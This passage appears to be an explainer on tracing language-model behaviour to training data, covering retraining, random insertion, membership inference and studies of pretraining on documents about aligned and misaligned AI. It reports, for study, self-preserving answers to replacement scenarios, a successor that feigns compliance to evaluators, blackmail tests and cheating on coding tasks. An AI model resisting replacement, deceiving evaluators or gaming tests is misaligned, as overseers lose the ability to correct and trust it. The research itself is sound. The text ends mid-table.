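# Attributing a model's behaviour to the content and timing of its training data

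## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to establish which of the texts a language model learned from are responsible for something the model does. The behaviour may be narrow, such as completing a particular newspaper paragraph word for word, or broad, such as a habit of agreeing with the user. A publisher may want to know whether a developer used its books. A developer wants to know which data to drop, and a safety researcher wants to know where a model's arguments against its own shutdown came from. They can't simply look up the answer, because a current model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of the texts overlap in content, and nobody gets to see the model that training would have produced without a particular text.

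Researchers have tried to trace behaviour to training data by retraining on altered data, inserting documents at random, using chance variation in training order and publication date, counting words in the corpus, and working backwards from gradients. These are all, more or less, attempts to measure the same quantity. Defining that quantity requires a rough understanding of how developers train a model.

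### From corpus to model

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Before training the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. The developer collects a corpus, shuffles it, cuts it into batches and runs the batches through the model one at a time. After each batch the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually followed, and nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, give a formula for this step, which in lighter notation reads

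$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, and $\nabla_t$ for the gradient of the loss on that step's batch, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The equation shows why timing could matter. The gradient depends on $w_{t-1}$, so the same text changes a model differently depending on what the model learned before. The size of the update also depends on $\eta$, which varies over the run. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the typical schedule as a warm-up followed by a decay. Every later step also moves the parameters again and may reverse the earlier change.

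An exposure is one instance of a training run processing a given text, and the dose is the number of exposures. Developers often make only one pass over the corpus, so a text usually has a dose of one unless the corpus contains copies of it.

Much of the difficulty comes from scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a model with 375 billion parameters trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 34 million tokens. A thousand-token article makes up roughly one part in 34,000 of its batch. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one point in its training, about every 250 steps, but over time deleted most of them, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. The remaining checkpoints are usually about 168 billion tokens apart, so comparing neighbouring ones reveals very little about the effect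 of any one article.

That long first stage on web-scale text is pretraining. Mid-training follows, a shorter stage on selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes code, mathematics or instructions into general data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over the course of it. Post-training comes last and shapes how the model answers users. It uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

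Reinforcement learning makes it hard to define a training text, because the model writes the answers it learns from. Changing one item early on also changes the later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts this later change as part of the item's effect.

Developers also announce a training cutoff, the date after which they say no text entered the training data. The cutoff limits what the model can have seen, but a text from before that date may still not be in the data, because crawlers miss pages and developers filter what they collect.

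### Measuring what an exposure did

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is the log-likelihood per token, which is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. It is measured in nats. A token given a probability of one half contributes about −0.69 nats, and a token given a probability of one contributes zero, so higher (less negative) values mean better prediction. Small differences are almost equal to percentage changes in probability, so a gain of 0.01 nats per token means that the model gives each token about 1% more probability, in the geometric average.

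In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, after replacing a small part of the original data with new documents. A single exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, beyond the change in similar documents that they had left out. This made each token about 2.2% more probable on average. Over a thousand tokens, the increase multiplies the probability of the whole text by nearly four billion, but it is invisible in practice because the probability of any exact thousand-token text is minute to begin with.

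### The missing model

With a measure in hand, the causal question is short. Let $Y(\text{with})$ be the behaviour of the model after a training run that included the text, and $Y(\text{without})$ the behaviour of the model that the same run would have produced without it. The effect of the text is

$$Y(\text{with}) - Y(\text{without})$$

Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes, in a framework developed largely by Donald Rubin. $Y$ can be the log-likelihood of a passage, the share of correct answers on a quiz, or the rate at which the model refuses a request. One training run yields only one of the two terms. To get the other, researchers have to train the counterfactual model or estimate how it would have behaved.

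Retraining a model with one text removed is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. It estimates the cost at $2.75 million, at two dollars per processor-hour. The Olmo team published its data and checkpoints for every stage, so an outsider could in principle repeat the run without a given text. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models. Researchers are therefore interested in ways to estimate what a model would have done without the text. Influence functions estimate this from gradients, and difference-in-differences estimates it from texts that the run had not yet processed.

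"Without the text" can mean two things, because deleting a document either shortens the training run or requires other text to replace it. Banaei and colleagues swapped documents in for ordinary text, so both of their runs processed the same number of tokens. Strictly, then, they measured the effect of the inserted documents relative to the text they replaced. This distinction hardly matters for one paper among billions of tokens, but if a filter removes a tenth of the corpus, the choice of replacement could largely determine the result.

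### Four questions under one name

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* concludes from recent work in the field that researchers should define the target quantity before choosing a method to approximate it. Much disagreement about what training data do comes from skipping that step, because "did this text cause it?" can refer to several different comparisons.

Suppose fifty articles in the corpus report the same election result. Deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, but deleting all fifty may remove the fact from the model, so adding up the individual effects would give the wrong answer for the group. Training on a group of documents is also easier to detect than training on a single document. Even with the counterfactual model available for comparison, the main statistic of Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged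 1% of the others. Thirteen matched pairs of documents, taken together, were enough to detect training on a collection with 80% power.

Measuring the effect of a text's content requires comparing a training run that includes the text with one that doesn't, while measuring the effect of its timing requires comparing runs that include it at different steps. In Lesci and colleagues' notation, $Y_c(x; g)$ is the model's performance on text $x$ at checkpoint $c$ if it was trained on $x$ at step $g$, and $g = \infty$ means it never was. The effect of the content at step $g$ is then $Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$, and the effect of moving the text from step $g'$ to step $g$ is $Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; g')$.

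Ordinary training runs make it hard to separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of its timing, because developers choose what comes late. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* reports that they commonly introduce high-quality data during the phase in which the learning rate drops fast. If late texts have a stronger effect, the cause may be their lateness, the low learning rate, or the quality for which they were selected. Researchers can distinguish these causes only if they assign positions independently of content, and even then the result depends on when they measure. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents from the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak gain, yet at the final checkpoint a document's position was only weakly related to its gain.

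A text's effect can be measured on one particular model or averaged over many training runs. Runs on identical data still produce somewhat different models, because a new random seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the batches. In *Position*, a June 2026 paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out that the two measurements give different answers because data seen later in training have more influence. A method that reshuffles the data and retrains averages over runs where the text appears early and runs where it appears late. If the text came near the end of the actual run, its effect on that model may be far larger than the average. *Position* also criticises published work for often confusing the two kinds of effect.

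Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show what the mix-up costs. Let $f$ be the output of a retrained model and $\hat f$ a prediction of it from the training data. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f)^2] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \mathbb{E}[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2]$$

Some of the uncertainty in an attribution comes from the method, and a better method can reduce it. The rest comes from variation between training runs with different random seeds, which no knowledge of the data can remove. Fixing the initial parameters and batch order removes this variation, but the answer then applies to only one model. Someone investigating a deployed model needs that answer, while a developer deciding whether to leave certain texts out of the next corpus needs the average across seeds.

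An average over training runs can also miss some effects of a data point. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. In a small regression task, they found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A text in a corpus might likewise make the rate of some behaviour more erratic between runs without changing its average. Retraining once and then asking the model a thousand questions does not provide a thousand independent checks, because all queries share the noise of a single run, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes.

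Many of the most exact results concern how well a model predicts a text it was trained on. People who worry about training data are usually concerned with wider behaviour, such as whether articles about fraud make a model more willing to deceive. A model can predict a story about deception very well and still be honest, and it can pick up a bias from thousands of sentences without being able to recite any of them.

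Showing that a training document resembles a behaviour does not show that it caused the behaviour, which needs a separate test. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this for factual knowledge and gender bias. They searched the training data for documents that matched benchmark items, modified those documents and retrained the checkpoints. The documents found by existing search methods did not fully explain the knowledge or the bias. A document that closely resembles a behaviour is therefore a reasonable candidate for its cause, but a search for resemblance may well miss others.

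### An invented case: from 10% to 30%

Suppose a developer tests a new model by letting it learn that its operator plans to replace it. The model gives self-preserving answers in 30% of trials, while its predecessor did so in 10%. Between the two training cutoffs, magazines and fan-fiction sites published many stories about AI systems that fight being switched off. The stories caused the 20-point rise only if the new model would have scored about 10% when trained without them, and nobody has trained that version.

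If a wave of such stories appeared, reviewers would quote them, columnists would argue about them, and researchers might, in the same months, publish transcripts of real models resisting shutdown. This is **correlated content**, which is other material that tends to appear with the suspected text and could cause the same behaviour. To separate the effects of the stories and the transcripts, researchers can remove one, keep the other, and retrain the model. Filtering out everything that mentions AI and shutdown would not help, because it would remove both. If the rate of the behaviour stays at 30% without the stories and falls without the transcripts, the stories contributed little to it.

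The new model may also have been different from the start. Perhaps it is larger than the old one, or its corpus holds more fiction of every kind, including decades-old novels. **Selection** is a difference like this, between models or between exposed and unexposed texts, that existed before the exposure. If the stories entered only in mid-training, researchers can check for selection with fairly little compute. They give the last checkpoint before the stories the same short post-training, so that it can answer questions, and then run the test. If the rate is already 30% at that point, the stories did not cause it. In a thoroughly shuffled pretraining run, no such checkpoint exists because the stories appear from the early steps on.

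The way texts are selected has seriously distorted results in membership inference, the task of deciding from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. Many benchmarks took texts from before a cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and others in which classifiers that never used the model beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks, because the two groups differed enough to be told apart from the texts alone.

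Another possible explanation is **maturation**, meaning change that further training or a newer model would have brought even without the suspected text. A more capable model follows the scenario better, works out that the memo about a "migration" means its own replacement, and writes a coherent plea where its predecessor rambled. If three earlier models in the line had scored 2%, 5% and 10% with no wave of stories, a further doubling would be unsurprising. A model of equal ability with an earlier training cutoff would be a useful comparison. A second training run of the same length, with other fiction in place of the stories, would be a better one.

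**Spillover** is the effect of a training text on the model's behaviour towards texts it was not trained on, and it can lead researchers to blame the wrong story. Suppose critics blame a celebrated novella because the new model gives it a much higher probability than the old one did and the self-preserving answers echo its plot. The novella may never have been in the corpus, as long as hundreds like it were. Banaei and colleagues measured this effect with scientific papers from the arXiv repository. Papers they never inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token after others from the same source were added. The inserted papers gained only 0.0232 more than their held-out partners. A researcher who looked only at a single paper's raw gain could therefore conclude that the model had trained on a paper it had not. To correct for spillover, researchers can compare each story with a held-out partner of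 the same kind, length and difficulty that was excluded from the corpus by a coin flip.

Spillover can also hide a real effect of the training data. Stories might raise a behaviour both in scenarios about shutdown and in scenarios about, say, a company facing closure. A tester who compared the two would see the same rise in both and could wrongly conclude that the stories did nothing. The control therefore has to come from a model trained without the stories.

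Two threats remain that don't involve the rest of the corpus. The first is that another event may coincide with the exposure. Suppose the developer also changed its post-training between the two releases so that models state their preferences frankly when asked. The new release then differs from the old one in both its post-training and its exposure to the stories, so comparing the two releases cannot separate their effects. Applying the old post-training to the new pretrained model, and the new post-training to the old one, would separate them.

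The score could also have gone up because the test changed. More vivid scenarios, or a new grader that counts "I would prefer to continue" as self-preservation, would raise the score even if the model stayed the same. To rule this out, both models have to take the same version of the test, scored by the same grader, who does not know which model wrote which answer.

One retraining experiment deals with most of this at once. The developer trains the new model again with the same recipe, order and seed, but replaces the stories with unrelated fiction of equal length, then applies the same post-training and gives the same test. If the replacement run scores 12%, the stories account for 18 of the 20 points in this model. Predicting whether they would do so in the next model requires an average over seeds, so the developer needs several such pairs of runs. At the price of *Olmo 3*, each new pair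 would cost about $5.5 million.

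## Retraining with content added, removed or rewritten

The most direct way to get the missing counterfactual model is to train it. Researchers call this an ablation when they remove one kind of content from the corpus and, more loosely, when they add or rewrite it. If the changed content is the only difference between the two models, selection and maturation cannot explain any difference in their behaviour.

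An ablation can show that a kind of content, such as all discussion of AI, made a difference, but not which documents within it were responsible. To study single documents, researchers more often insert texts at random into one training run, which costs far less. Few can afford to repeat an ablation with several seeds. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put the cost of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000. That is about an eightieth of the estimate for *Olmo 3*, but they still trained only one seed per version.

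### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might associate this behaviour with AI and behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. To test for it, they compared four versions of the same model, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training.

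The unfiltered version used the corpus as it was, and the filtered version left out most text about AI. The other two versions kept the natural text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of each stage (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in mid-training). These documents described AI systems choosing a misaligned action in one version, and choosing the aligned action in similar situations in the other.

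The misalignment score was the share of questions on which the model picked the worse of two options. In one question, the model must choose between designing a successor that adopts the developers' goals and designing one that is loyal to the model's own values but appears compliant to evaluators. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions from published material on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, most of them based on articles and podcast transcripts. The documents covered none of the scenarios in the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks, so any change on those questions is spillover.

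The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers that Tice and colleagues measured. It also includes versions trained on the synthetic documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra stage of a billion tokens at the end. The last column gives results without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation).

| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
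|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AI, mid-training only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AI, last 1% | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Aligned AI, mid-training only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Aligned AI, last 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

Adding documents about aligned AI throughout training cut the rate from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions the documents did not cover. Comparing the effects of documents about aligned and misaligned AI is more informative.

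Those two sets of documents cover the same topics in the same formats, were written by the same models, and differ mainly in what the AI decides to do. The gap between them, 51% against 9%, is therefore hard to attribute to subject matter or style. On the textbook questions the gap is 34 points, but all of it comes from the documents about aligned AI.

The comparison with the filtered model is much harder to interpret. Tice and colleagues filtered by keyword, tuning the list to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of misalignment discourse while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers, and the flagged documents included news about mine-detecting robots and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. To keep the length of training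 constant, the team replaced the flagged text with about 46 billion tokens repeated from the rest of the corpus. The fall from 45% to 31% could come from the missing stories about hostile AI, from other missing text about AI and technology, or from the repeats.

Some of the misaligned answers in the 45% may also reflect the unfiltered model's preference for one answer position rather than the content of the options. Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference of all their models.

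The model also saw a large amount of targeted text. The documents about aligned AI come to about two million tokens for every article question, and they resemble short, dense articles on what the AI did and why. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. A model given 881 million tokens of such stories in mid-training did far worse on the test than one given the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be the similarity between the targeted documents and the questions. The fall to 9% is therefore an estimate of what purpose-written text can do, and is little evidence about the effect of the novels and films that people usually blame.

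### What survived further training

All four models then went through the same post-training: 2.15 million example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The model trained with documents about aligned AI kept a large advantage. With a system prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, it gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The advantage of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the system prompt.

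Oddly, the model that trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout scored 27% after post-training, better than the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. It is hard to know how seriously to take this, because each version was trained with only one seed and the error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

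They also continued training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code to see whether harmless fine-tuning would bring the old tendencies back. The rates stayed about the same as after post-training. But after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four versions became broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment. No version was consistently more resistant than the others.

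Olmo 3 7B, a reference model whose post-training recipe the researchers largely copied, scored 15% on the article questions without training on any of the synthetic documents. It is much more capable than the unfiltered model, scoring 86% on a set of school mathematics problems compared with 35%. Ordinary improvements in training can therefore produce nearly the same score as the documents about aligned AI, so it is uncertain how much the documents would add to a better model.

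### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. The first trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), the second trained on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third skipped this step. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the effect.

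On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The gaps between them were smaller, especially on the textbook questions. All three versions gave far more aligned answers than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The order did not hold on tests that were less similar to the documents. OpenAI used seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with the company's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to blackmail someone in a scenario that tempts the model to do so. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five. The aligned version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned version on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The three versions' averages did not differ significantly in agentic tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass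 only by cheating.

Both versions with extra documents matched or beat the version without them on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about alignment may make the topic more salient to the model. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of extra training in general, because the version without the documents skipped that training step. A fourth version, trained on 340 million tokens about something else, would have helped.

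Both studies found that training on documents about AI behaviour changes a model's answers to closely related questions, and that some of the effect outlasts post-training. They differ on how far to extrapolate from this. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment in pretraining, based on two-option questions that they acknowledge are simplistic. OpenAI found that shifts on those same questions did not predict behaviour in realistic tasks. It also says this result might not be final, because it may have used too little of this material or introduced it too late, and because models trained on it may be better at recognising a test.

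### How easily later training overrides the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) supply the missing control and vary dose and model size. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. One set of mid-training documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, another describes dispatchers who maximise profit, and the control model receives the same number of tokens of unrelated text. Because the world is fictional, the original corpus contains no correlated content about it, whereas no study of real AI discourse can avoid such content.

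After mid-training, the models learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive recommended the same ship. Baines and colleagues then tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if its mid-training documents had described the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if they had described profit. So the documents determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 13% of the time, even though it had seen 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

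This is a plausible but unproven explanation of the OpenAI result. If mid-training mostly determines what later training leaves open, a long stage of reinforcement learning with clear rewards could leave little for mid-training to determine. Baines and colleagues saw something similar in another model when they replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning. The charter documents produced an uplift of 34% with supervised examples, but only 8% with reinforcement learning when the model did not reason in writing first.

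The effect also depended on whether the documents demonstrated a behaviour or only described it. In a further experiment, post-training demonstrated only five of the seven rules. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two rules with general descriptions of the same length. An ablation that uses synthetic demonstrations may therefore overstate the effect of natural text that only discusses a behaviour.

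Results from one model size can overstate or understate the effect at another. The documents had no effect on the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, at any dose up to 50 million tokens, but they did affect models with 12 billion or more.

### Rewriting documents between two checkpoints

Retraining a whole model is wasteful if the question concerns something it learned in a short stretch of training. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore go back to a saved checkpoint, change the text that came next, and repeat only that stretch. Let $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$ be successive checkpoints and $D_t$ the text between them. The procedure is as follows:

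1. Select test items that show the behaviour at $M_t$, such as facts that the model has just learned.
2. Find the documents in $D_t$ that might be responsible.
3. Replace or edit those documents, and train again from $M_{t-1}$ with everything else in its original order. Call the result $M_t^{\text{int}}$.

The effect of the documents is the difference between $M_t$ and $M_t^{\text{int}}$ in accuracy on the selected items.

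The team applied this to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at points between 1,000 and 6,000 steps into training. Each run took only 150 or 500 steps, so the team could do three to five per condition. The repeats were necessary because runs gave different results even with the same starting point and the same data in the same order. The team attributes these differences to noise from splitting the work across processors. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they had selected questions that the model had just learned to answer. Models retrained on unchanged data got only 78% to 90% of these right. Comparing a single run with the original checkpoint would therefore have led the team to blame the removed documents for some of that loss.

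The experiment on factual knowledge used simple relations such as "the capital of France is Paris". The documents that seem most likely to teach this fact are those that mention both France and Paris. Replacing all such documents for the selected facts changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the text. Accuracy fell, but remained 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score from always giving the most common answer for that type of relation. The learning disappeared only when every document that mentioned either name was replaced, which changed between 17% and 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the larger intervention had not simply damaged the model.

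Harder questions have no pair of names to search for, so the team used two retrieval methods. BM25 scores documents by shared keywords, and DPR compares numerical representations of their meaning. The team replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% with BM25 and to 59.4% with DPR, against a baseline of 25%. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, it fell from 89.8% to only 76.0% with BM25 and 86.0% with DPR.

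Several things could explain why so much of the knowledge remained. The searches were imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents, and rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and the search method. The model may also combine facts from several documents, none of which looks relevant alone. And the team left all training data before $M_{t-1}$ unchanged, so the model may have learned much of the knowledge from earlier documents. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A behaviour can survive even a thorough removal of direct examples, as when models learn rules of grammar from indirect evidence.

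The gender-bias experiment changed much less of each document. In the test, the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." A biased model does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues took documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed this bias, and swapped the gender of the pronouns that fitted the stereotype. This reduced the bias in both models, for both male and female stereotypes. This kind of rewrite keeps the topic, length and most of the wording, so it removes far less correlated content than a filter does. It is still slightly imprecise, because the swap also changed pronouns that referred to someone else in the same document.

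### The same content early or late

The team also moved documents from the stretch of training after a checkpoint to the stretch before it, which made the model learn some facts sooner. With BM25 matches, the larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions that it would normally have learned later rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. The time of exposure therefore affects when a model learns something. Testing whether it also affects the finished model requires moving content between stages and training to the end.

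Tice and colleagues varied when synthetic documents about AI appeared in training. Before post-training, documents added in the last 1% of training had the largest effect, whether they lowered or raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, with a tenth of the synthetic tokens used in the full-length versions. After post-training, documents about aligned AI worked best when they had been present throughout (a rate of 13%, against 24% for mid-training only and 15% for the last 1%). Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate above the unfiltered model's only when they were added late. However, the versions also differed in ways other than timing. Synthetic text made up half of the final stage and about 1% of the others, and the final stage added a billion training tokens that the unfiltered baseline did not receive.

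In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only safe text, and introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. The safety data consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and, in some versions, tags marking harmful passages. A fourth model received no safety data.

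With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction training. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. When Sam and colleagues instead used a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to a harm tag, starting at 0% was best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means.

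Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity alone cannot explain the pattern because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. This argument assumes that more is always better. If a moderate amount is best, the same pattern could appear without any effect of timing.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to holding the amount of added content fixed while varying its timing. The researchers had a model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, guided by a constitution, a written set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. One version of their model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another was trained on them only in mid-training, when the researchers brought back the annotated documents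 but computed the loss on the reflections alone. The two versions therefore learned from exactly the same tokens and differed in when the reflections came. For their filtered baseline, the researchers similarly kept harmful documents in the batches but excluded them from the loss, so they didn't need replacement text.

The version with reflections throughout training followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky options in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Its lead over the mid-training version on those dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Reflections in mid-training alone did not improve the dilemma results, but they improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) as much as or more than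 reflections throughout training. Minder and colleagues also found that the gains shrank when post-training did not match the persona in the reflections.

This is good evidence that the best time to add content depends on the behaviour, at least in small models, but weaker evidence that early exposure itself matters. Reflections throughout pretraining are spread over hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text, while reflections in mid-training are concentrated in a short stage with a falling learning rate. Spacing, variety or the learning rate could each explain the difference. None of these three studies gave a model the content only at the start of training, which would show whether the effects of early exposure last.

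## Inserting documents at random into a training run

Researchers can choose at random which documents to insert into a training run, so that selection doesn't distort the comparison with the documents left out. Documents that enter a corpus in the usual way are often older, more popular and more widely quoted than those that don't, so a model may predict them better even if it never trained on them. If researchers flip a fair coin to choose which of two documents to insert, the inserted documents are on average just as old, popular and predictable as the ones left out. The two groups also match on average in traits that nobody thought to measure. Some imbalance will remain by chance, but it shrinks as the number of documents grows, and researchers can calculate how large it is likely to be.

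Early experiments inserted text into short stretches of training. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training from checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and added 100 passages published after Pythia's training corpus was collected. Newer studies insert thousands of documents into a complete training stage or run.

### Membership inference and its measures

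Many insertion studies test whether someone could tell from the model which documents were inserted. Researchers call this membership inference, and they call a method for doing it an attack. An attack scores each text, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be a member (a text in the training data). The simplest score is the text's log-likelihood per token.

Researchers commonly grade an attack in two ways. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The other measure is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of members that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1% of non-members. If members tend to score only slightly higher than non-members, an attack can have a respectable AUC but still identify few members at that threshold.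 Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of using a particular book needs the second measure.

Both measures require texts whose membership in the training data is known. Random insertion provides them, whereas benchmarks that split texts by date confound membership with age. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches members with similar non-members after the fact, which controls only for the properties used in the matching.

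### Repeating a stage of OLMo 2

The experiment by Banaei and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, is the most detailed of its kind. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which develops OLMo, had released the checkpoint from which mid-training of OLMo 2 1B began, along with the data and the random seed that determines their order. The team could therefore repeat the official stage, which has 23,852 updates on a total of 50 billion tokens. AI2's own run served as the counterfactual model, so they only had to train the altered version. They proceeded as follows:

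1. Collect documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For those meant to be new to the model, search all of OLMo's earlier training data and discard any that share a passage of 40 words or more with it.
2. Within each source, group documents by length, sort them by how well the starting checkpoint predicts them, and pair neighbours.
3. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
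4. Replace pieces of the original data with the inserted documents, spread across the stage, and leave everything else in its original order.
5. Score both documents of each pair with both final models.

Altogether they inserted 7,814 documents, some of them several times, which replaced 0.135% of the tokens.

Let $L_{\text{treat}}(d)$ be the log-likelihood per token of document $d$ under the altered model, and $L_{\text{ctrl}}(d)$ the same under AI2's model. The document's gain is

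$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treat}}(d) - L_{\text{ctrl}}(d)$$

and the average effect over $N$ pairs is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(\tau(a_1) - \tau(b_1)) + \dots + (\tau(a_N) - \tau(b_N))}{N}$$

where $a_i$ is the inserted document of pair $i$ and $b_i$ its held-out partner. Suppose an inserted paper rises from −2.50 to −2.44 nats per token and its partner from −2.48 to −2.44. Their gains are 0.06 and 0.04, so this pair contributes 0.02. The first subtraction removes the difficulty of each text, and the second removes changes that the other inserted documents caused in both.

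The coin flip would make the average comparison fair even without AI2's counterfactual model, but documents differ so much in difficulty that the noise would hide an effect this small. Comparing with that model removes most of the noise.

### One document and thirteen pairs

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document of each pair inserted once. The average effect was 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. If insertion had no effect, each pair's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so Banaei and colleagues flipped the signs at random 100,000 times to test whether the result could be due to chance. None of the resulting averages came close to the observed one.

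Yet the gain was a poor predictor of whether any single document was a member. The AUC was 0.767, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was only 3.8%. Part of the problem is using a single threshold for all sources, since even held-out documents gained, and by very different amounts.

| Source | Average gain of held-out documents (nats per token) | Additional effect of insertion | Members caught at 1% false positives, with a separate threshold for each source |
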